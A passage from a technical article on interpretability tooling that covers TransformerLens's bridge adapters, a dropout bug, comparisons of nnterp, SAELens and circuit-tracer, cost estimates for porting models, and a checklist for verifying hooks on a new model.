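The batch includes an adapter for the multimodal class that Meta used for Scout and Maverick, so the bridge should be able to load them. But the contributors tested the adapter only on a tiny model. They tested it only with text because that model's checkpoint lacked the files needed to process images.

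### Older bugs the batch exposed

Adding each new architecture also tested the code that all adapters share. Some of the faults this exposed were unrelated to the new model, including the MPT naming problem and a registry bug that erased phase 4 scores whenever the library read and rewrote an entry.

The dropout bug mentioned earlier was more serious. A PyTorch module's `training` flag switches dropout on, and calling `eval()` clears the flag before the finished model is used.

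The bridge's wrappers passed every change to this flag to the original modules inside them, so the wrappers' own flags stayed on. This was harmless in delegated attention, where the original module does the calculation. In recomputed attention, the wrapper applied dropout itself and checked its own flag, so dropout stayed on. At a dropout rate of 0.1, an attention probability of 0.5 became 0 one time in ten and 0.56 otherwise, because dropout scales up the values it keeps.

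To measure the effect of removing an attention head, a researcher compares a normal run with an edited one. With dropout on, the two runs would differ even if the head did nothing. A test that only checks whether an edit changes the output would also pass, because dropout alone changes the output.

The tiny Seed-OSS checkpoint exposed the bug because its configuration sets dropout to 0.1. Most recent models set it to zero, which is probably why nobody had noticed the bug before. The contributors made each wrapper keep its own flag. They also made the bridge turn dropout off when it finishes building a model, because it adds the wrappers after Transformers has called `eval()`. A new test checks that running the same input twice gives the same output.

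The batch also fixed text generation in hybrid models such as Bamba, which had crashed because the bridge assumed every state-space model stored its state the way the original Mamba does. And it corrected a rotation setting that DeepSeek-V3's component tests had ignored.

### What agents leave for people to do

Agents clearly speed up the first port. Llama 4 had gone more than a year without an adapter, and the batch added one, along with adapters for dozens of others. But the project's history doesn't record how many hours the work took, what the agent cost to run or how long people spent on review, so nobody can calculate the saving from it. Since Claude is named as a co-author, it is also unclear which decisions Claude made and which a person made.

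Some of the diagnosis in the batch is careful. When Bamba's generated text differed from Hugging Face's at the last token, the contributors measured the difference rather than dismissing it as rounding. The original model's results varied by 0.019 depending on whether it reused saved calculations, and the top two tokens were only 0.0027 apart. The original code could therefore pick either token, so the bridge did not cause the mismatch.

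TransformerLens's rules require this kind of evidence and tell agents never to attribute a difference to rounding without testing it. One test is to repeat the comparison at higher precision. If the difference stays about the same size, it is a bug, and if it shrinks by roughly eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding (TransformerLens). The rules also forbid agents from inventing test counts, skipping a failing test to make a pull request pass, or dismissing a failure as an old problem. Reviewers rerun the tests themselves.

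Rerunning tests won't catch mistakes that the tests share with the code. In pull request 1574, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 co-authored, a contributor added code to load saved files for an analysis method called the Jacobian lens. The code expected the number of prompts under the name `n_prompts`, but real files store it as `n_done`, so the code would have rejected them. Catching this required knowing what real files looked like. Larson's review led to several rounds of changes, and the contributor eventually based the test on the exact format of a real file.

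Review gets harder as pull requests grow. Besides adding the 56 architectures, the batch moved repeated code from about 40 adapters, including many older ones, into shared functions. Six closely related adapters, including those for Marian and M2M100, shrank from 948 lines to 282. The shared code should reduce future upkeep, but a mistake in it could affect models that worked before. The contributors retested only a handful of models after each round of changes.

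The batch also needed repairs before it was finished. Its last 25 or so commits don't name Claude as co-author, which suggests a person did much of this work. Some fix bugs in the GLM-4.7-Flash, Llama 4 and Marian adapters, all of which had scored 100 in phase 1. Others update layer names that had changed in version 5.13 of Transformers. Within weeks, pull request 1621 corrected differences from Hugging Face's outputs in gpt-oss and OLMo 3, which already had adapters before the batch, and pull request 1642 cleaned up the BLOOM adapter.

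Agents can't supply the missing hardware either. The contributors added a "provisional" status for models tested without a Hugging Face copy alongside. Skipping the copy halves the memory needed for phase 1 but removes the comparison that makes the phase useful. The bridge can also halve memory by running a model in 16-bit precision, but the larger rounding errors can hide small bugs. A volunteer with access to large GPUs may now help more by running `verify_models` on Seed-OSS-36B or Llama 4 Scout than by writing another adapter.

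## Which approach suits a given model and question?

Most researchers never have to port a model themselves, so they need to know whether an existing tool can access the activations their experiment uses and how much work it will take to keep their code running.

### Six questions to ask first

The first two questions can rule a tool out. The other four mostly affect how much work it saves.

1. Which activations does the experiment need, and does it edit them? Nearly every tool gives access to the residual stream and to the outputs of attention and the MLP. Queries, keys and values are harder to get. nnterp doesn't offer them, and Dumas puts them last on a list of features he would like others to contribute, ordered by usefulness. Attention probabilities need extra care, because a tool may let researchers read them but not change them.

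2. Has anyone verified the model in a tool? Researchers can look up the exact checkpoint in TransformerLens's table, or the model class in nnterp's list. If the bridge has an adapter but nobody has verified the checkpoint, the loading option `load_weights=False` builds the bridge from the configuration alone. TransformerLens suggests this for checking shapes before loading the weights.

3. How many architectures will the study compare? For a single architecture, the model's own module names are good enough. With more than one, each script needs a separate version for every architecture unless the tool has shared names.

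4. Does the analysis need processed weights? Direct logit attribution usually does, which favours TransformerLens. Sparse autoencoders usually need the opposite. Most of them learned from unprocessed activations, so SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual for a library that trains and runs them, advises loading the model without processing.

5. Does the project depend on existing code or trained dictionaries? A dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, works properly only on the kind of activation it learned from. SAELens stores the name of the hook point with each autoencoder, and sometimes the Hugging Face name as well.

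6. How long must the code keep running? For a paper due in two months, pinned versions are enough. A project that will add new models for years needs someone to maintain it, and it shouldn't depend on features that TransformerLens plans to remove.

If two answers conflict, the earlier question usually matters more. The main exception is a study that needs dictionaries for every layer. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that training a decent dictionary takes hours on a single high-end GPU. Training one for each of 40 layers takes long enough that choosing a model that already has a set is often easier.

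### Five example projects

The first project is a circuit analysis of GPT-2, which aims to find the heads and MLPs behind one behaviour. It needs access to individual heads and often folded weights, and TransformerLens provides both for GPT-2. A new project should use the bridge in compatibility mode, because the maintainers intend to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. Projects with working HookedTransformer code have no hard deadline to migrate. HookedTransformer would also be better for an experiment that reruns the last few blocks thousands of times, because the bridge can't start partway through the model.

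Another researcher wants to steer the residual stream of a model that came out last week. This experiment changes one activation per layer, so it isn't worth waiting for an adapter. If Transformers can load the model, nnterp can probably steer it in one line:

```
model.steer(layers=[5, 10], steering_vector=v, factor=1.5)
```

The same function can limit the edit to certain tokens or to one prompt in a batch. If nnterp doesn't recognize the module names, the researcher can supply them or use NNsight directly. The choice would change if the model had several parallel residual streams, as Hy4-Preview does. The researcher would then have to read the modeling file and decide which stream to steer.

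The third project applies the logit lens to ten model families, and nnterp is again the best choice. Its tested classes include ten families that need no porting: BLOOM, Gemma, GLM, GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, OPT, Phi-3, Qwen and SmolLM3. Its built-in logit lens function returns next-token probabilities for each prompt and layer in the same format for every model. If the study also compared queries or single heads, the bridge would be better. If one of the ten were a state-space model such as Mamba, it would need separate code, because nnterp requires every layer to have attention.

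Editing single attention heads in a new mixture-of-experts model is the hardest of the five cases, and the right tool depends on the edit. To switch off a head, the researcher can use the NNsight method described earlier, which works without an adapter in most models because the experts usually replace only the MLP.

A researcher who wants to change where a head attends needs editable attention probabilities. nnterp offers them for Mixtral and for Qwen3's mixture-of-experts class, but Dumas still listed gpt-oss, DBRX and Qwen2's mixture-of-experts class as unfinished in the 2025 nnterp paper. For a model that nnterp doesn't cover, the best option is a bridge adapter that recomputes attention, because an adapter that delegates attention to the original code doesn't make the probabilities editable.

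Whichever tool the researcher uses, removing an attention head from a mixture-of-experts model also changes the router's input, so different experts may run. A large effect could come from the loss of the head itself or from the change in experts. The researcher can check whether the experts changed by saving the router's choices with and without the head.

The last project is to reproduce a 2023 notebook that uses TransformerLens. The researcher should install the version the author used, which would be a 1.x release, along with the versions of PyTorch and Transformers from that time. Meyer promised that code written for version 2.0 would keep working throughout the 2.x releases, but that promise doesn't cover version 1. Version 3.0 also removed the `cache_all` function and the `move_model` parameter, which old notebooks may use.

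If the old packages no longer install, a 2.x release is the next best choice. TransformerLens still gives instructions for installing one on Python 3.8 and 3.9.

Reproducing the old numbers doesn't show that they were right. Llama 2's logits were off by around 1 until version 1.11.0, so a faithful reproduction of an earlier experiment would include the error. A researcher who only wants to know whether the finding holds can skip the old version and rerun the notebook on a current one.

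### Estimating the cost

A rough estimate of the work has three parts:

total hours = setup + architectures × hours to port and check + upgrades × repair hours

Setup is the time it takes to learn the tool. Upgrades are the project's moves to new versions of Transformers, and repair hours are the time each upgrade requires for fixes across all the project's models.

The projects don't publish the hours their ports took, so the inputs below are illustrative. They describe a study with six scripts that analyze individual heads. With direct wrapping, each script takes two hours to adapt and check, so each new architecture takes 12 hours. With an adapter, the researcher spends eight hours writing and checking it, and the scripts then run unchanged. The totals assume two upgrades.

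| Illustrative hours | Direct wrapping | Writing adapters | Using existing adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Port and check, per architecture | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Repair, per architecture and upgrade | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for one architecture | 20 | 38 | 10 |
| Total for ten architectures | 164 | 128 | 46 |

Wrapping one architecture directly takes 4 + 12 + 2 × 2 = 20 hours, while writing an adapter for it takes 28 + 8 + 2 × 1 = 38 hours. For ten architectures, adapters save 36 hours in total.

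For a study with A architectures, direct wrapping takes 4 + 16A hours and writing adapters takes 28 + 10A. Both take 68 hours when A = 4, so direct wrapping suits a study with fewer than four architectures, and adapters suit one with more.

The break-even point depends heavily on the number of upgrades and even more on the number of scripts. With no upgrades, it rises to six architectures. With six upgrades, adapters take less total time from the third architecture onwards, so a long project has more reason to write them. With only two scripts, direct wrapping takes four hours per architecture instead of 12, and its total of 4 + 8A hours is lower than the adapters' total for any number of architectures.

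This comparison is also slightly unfair to direct wrapping, because a careful programmer would put all the module names in one shared file instead of repeating them in each of the six scripts. But that file would do much the same job as an adapter, and the programmer would have to write and test it without the bridge's existing components. nnterp offers a ready-made version for the activations it covers.

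Coding agents could reduce the porting hours in both columns. They would help less with checking, since someone still has to decide whether each activation is the right one.

Using an adapter that already exists takes the least work by far, even after allowing two hours per architecture to check it, so it's worth spending ten minutes looking for one before writing any code. The estimate leaves out the months of paid work that Meyer and Larson put into the bridge itself, which a team building its own would have to add.

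### What researchers recommend and use

Published recommendations differ. Larson wrote in April 2026 that new work should target the bridge. While the bridge was still in beta, SAELens recommended its own extension of HookedTransformer for any model that both systems supported, such as GPT-2 or Gemma 2, because that extension was more mature. For Gemma 3, which HookedTransformer didn't support, SAELens recommended a version built on the bridge.

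SAELens's reason was sound at the time but is weaker now that the bridge has had months of fixes. Either approach would work for a short project on GPT-2, but Larson's advice is better for a project that will continue into TransformerLens 4.

SAELens's warning about processed weights is less outdated. Suppose an autoencoder's feature adds the first two entries of the residual stream, subtracts 2 and outputs zero if the result is negative. For the vector (1, 2, 6), the feature's value is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Centring the weights, as HookedTransformer does by default for GPT-2, turns the vector into (−2, −1, 3). The feature's sum is now −2 − 1 − 2 = −5, so it outputs zero. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, but a researcher using the centred weights would wrongly conclude that the feature did not contribute to them.

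SAELens doesn't tie its users to TransformerLens. Its front page describes the autoencoders as ordinary PyTorch modules that accept activations from any source. The usage guide has an example with a plain PyTorch hook, which includes a useful precaution:

```
hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
```

This line works whether a layer returns a tuple or a tensor, so the change in Transformers 4.54 would not have broken it. The guide's NNsight example, however, always takes `output[0]`. If the layer returns a plain tensor, this drops the batch dimension, and the code fails a few lines later when it uses three indices on a two-dimensional result.

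EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also has a library for sparse autoencoders. The library uses hook names such as `layers.10`, and its example loads the language model directly through Hugging Face Transformers. This approach is reasonable for a library that mainly needs the residual stream.

circuit-tracer makes heavier demands on its backend, the tool that runs the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how the library finds the features that lead a model to a particular next word. It uses transcoders, networks that predict an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. The library holds the attention probabilities and the normalization scales fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. A single backward pass from a feature then gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on it. To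 do this, the backend has to reach into the attention, normalization and MLP of every block.

The library can use either TransformerLens, the default, or NNsight. It uses TransformerLens through a class that inherits from HookedTransformer. Hanna and colleagues write that the NNsight backend covers every language model on Hugging Face but is slower and experimental. The NNsight backend also can't move the model out of GPU memory during the calculation, which matters because the transcoders are often much larger than the model.

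They also write that new models can be added to TransformerLens "relatively easily", but a later announcement suggests otherwise. Less than three months afterwards, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced that circuit-tracer could now handle Gemma 3 through NNsight. Users could add any other Transformers model by writing a simple mapping.

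circuit-tracer kept the old backend as well. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the page for a package built from a copy of the project, lists NNsight as a requirement for Gemma 3 and TransformerLens as the faster default for other models. It warns that the NNsight version may lack some functions, whereas the 2025 paper described the two as equivalent. Researchers who need a particular function should test it on the backend they plan to use.

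The available transcoders may limit users of circuit-tracer more than the backend does. The package page lists transcoder sets for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. For any other model, someone has to train a transcoder for every MLP first.

Neuronpedia moved all its production work to interp-engine. Lin's reasons include speed and no longer having to write special cases for each model. The extra speed let the site raise its usage limits and host larger models.

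Open Skill Index's *Skillshub transformer-lens*, a guide for coding agents, recommends TransformerLens for circuits and patching, SAELens for sparse autoencoders, and NNsight or pyvene for models that aren't transformers. The last recommendation is partly out of date because TransformerLens now has adapters for Mamba, though Larson described them as rough at launch. The guide also still names Meyer as the maintainer, so an agent that relies on it may overlook the bridge.

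These projects mostly chose tools to suit the models and functions they needed. Two of them, circuit-tracer and SAELens, kept HookedTransformer for older models and added a wrapper or bridge for Gemma 3. This suggests that projects moved away from reimplementation mainly to cover more models, and kept it for its speed, memory use and maturity.

### When is a reimplementation still worth it?

Reimplementation works best for a small model that won't change. GPT-2's architecture has been fixed since 2019, so a correct copy needs no new features. Whoever writes the copy can check every activation against the original model's once, keep the results as a test, and pin the few packages the code depends on.

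A short implementation is also easier to read than a wrapper. A student can follow one token through a few hundred lines of code, print any value along the way and see where a hook acts. With a bridge, the student has to read the adapter, the bridge's wrapper and Hugging Face's modeling file. Callum McDougall wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

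Researchers also have full control over code they wrote themselves. They can add a hook between any two operations, start a run from a saved activation or change the order of a calculation to save memory. A researcher who trains a toy model from scratch may have no outside code to wrap, in which case the simplest approach is to write the model with hooks from the start.

Supporters of wrapping can reply that most of these advantages disappear as the code grows. HookedTransformer has dozens of settings, many unrelated to GPT-2, so a student can no longer read it in an afternoon. Hugging Face's modeling files are also meant to be readable from top to bottom. A researcher who learns on a clean copy will still have to deal with the original code when moving to a newer model.

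The reply is convincing for a library that wants to support many architectures, but much less convincing for a course or a study of one small model. Such a project has only one architecture to support and may never need upgrades, so it can avoid the main drawbacks of reimplementation. Today, the sensible way to reimplement is to write a small, separate implementation of that model, since a new course built on HookedTransformer would have to be rewritten when HookedTransformer is removed.

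circuit-tracer is a harder case for supporters of wrapping, because its default backend is faster and uses less memory. But that backend is also older and better developed, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from reimplementation itself.

### A short check before trusting a new model

These checks need two prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". The researcher should confirm that the token counts match, put both prompts in one batch without padding and, if memory allows, use 32-bit precision.

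1. Record the setup. Save the exact checkpoint, the versions of the tool and of Transformers, the precision, the attention setting and the token numbers. If a result changes later, this is the first place to look.

2. Compare the logits with those from plain Transformers, using the same tokens and settings. Turn weight processing off for this comparison.

3. Print the shape of every activation the experiment uses. The residual stream should be 2 × tokens × width. If the first dimension is missing, the code has probably kept only one prompt.

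4. Check that the parts add up. In a Llama-style block, the stream entering the block plus the outputs of attention and the MLP should equal the stream leaving it. Models with extra normalizations or scaling need a different sum, which the researcher can take from the modeling file.

5. Make an edit with a known result. For the residual stream, copy the France prompt's activations after block 10 into the Japan prompt, at every token. In a model with a single stream, the remaining blocks now receive the same input for both prompts, so the final logits should match. If they differ by more than rounding, the hook may be in the wrong place or acting on an unused copy, or the later blocks may receive information by another route. For a single head, set its output to zero and check that the attention output changes by exactly that head's contribution.

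6. If the project uses a sparse autoencoder, count the active features per token on ordinary text and measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Compare both with the published figures. SAELens's NNsight example leaves out the first token when it counts, and the comparison should treat that token the same way as the published figure does. If the count is several times too high or the reconstruction is poor, the likely causes are the wrong layer, the wrong hook point or processed weights.
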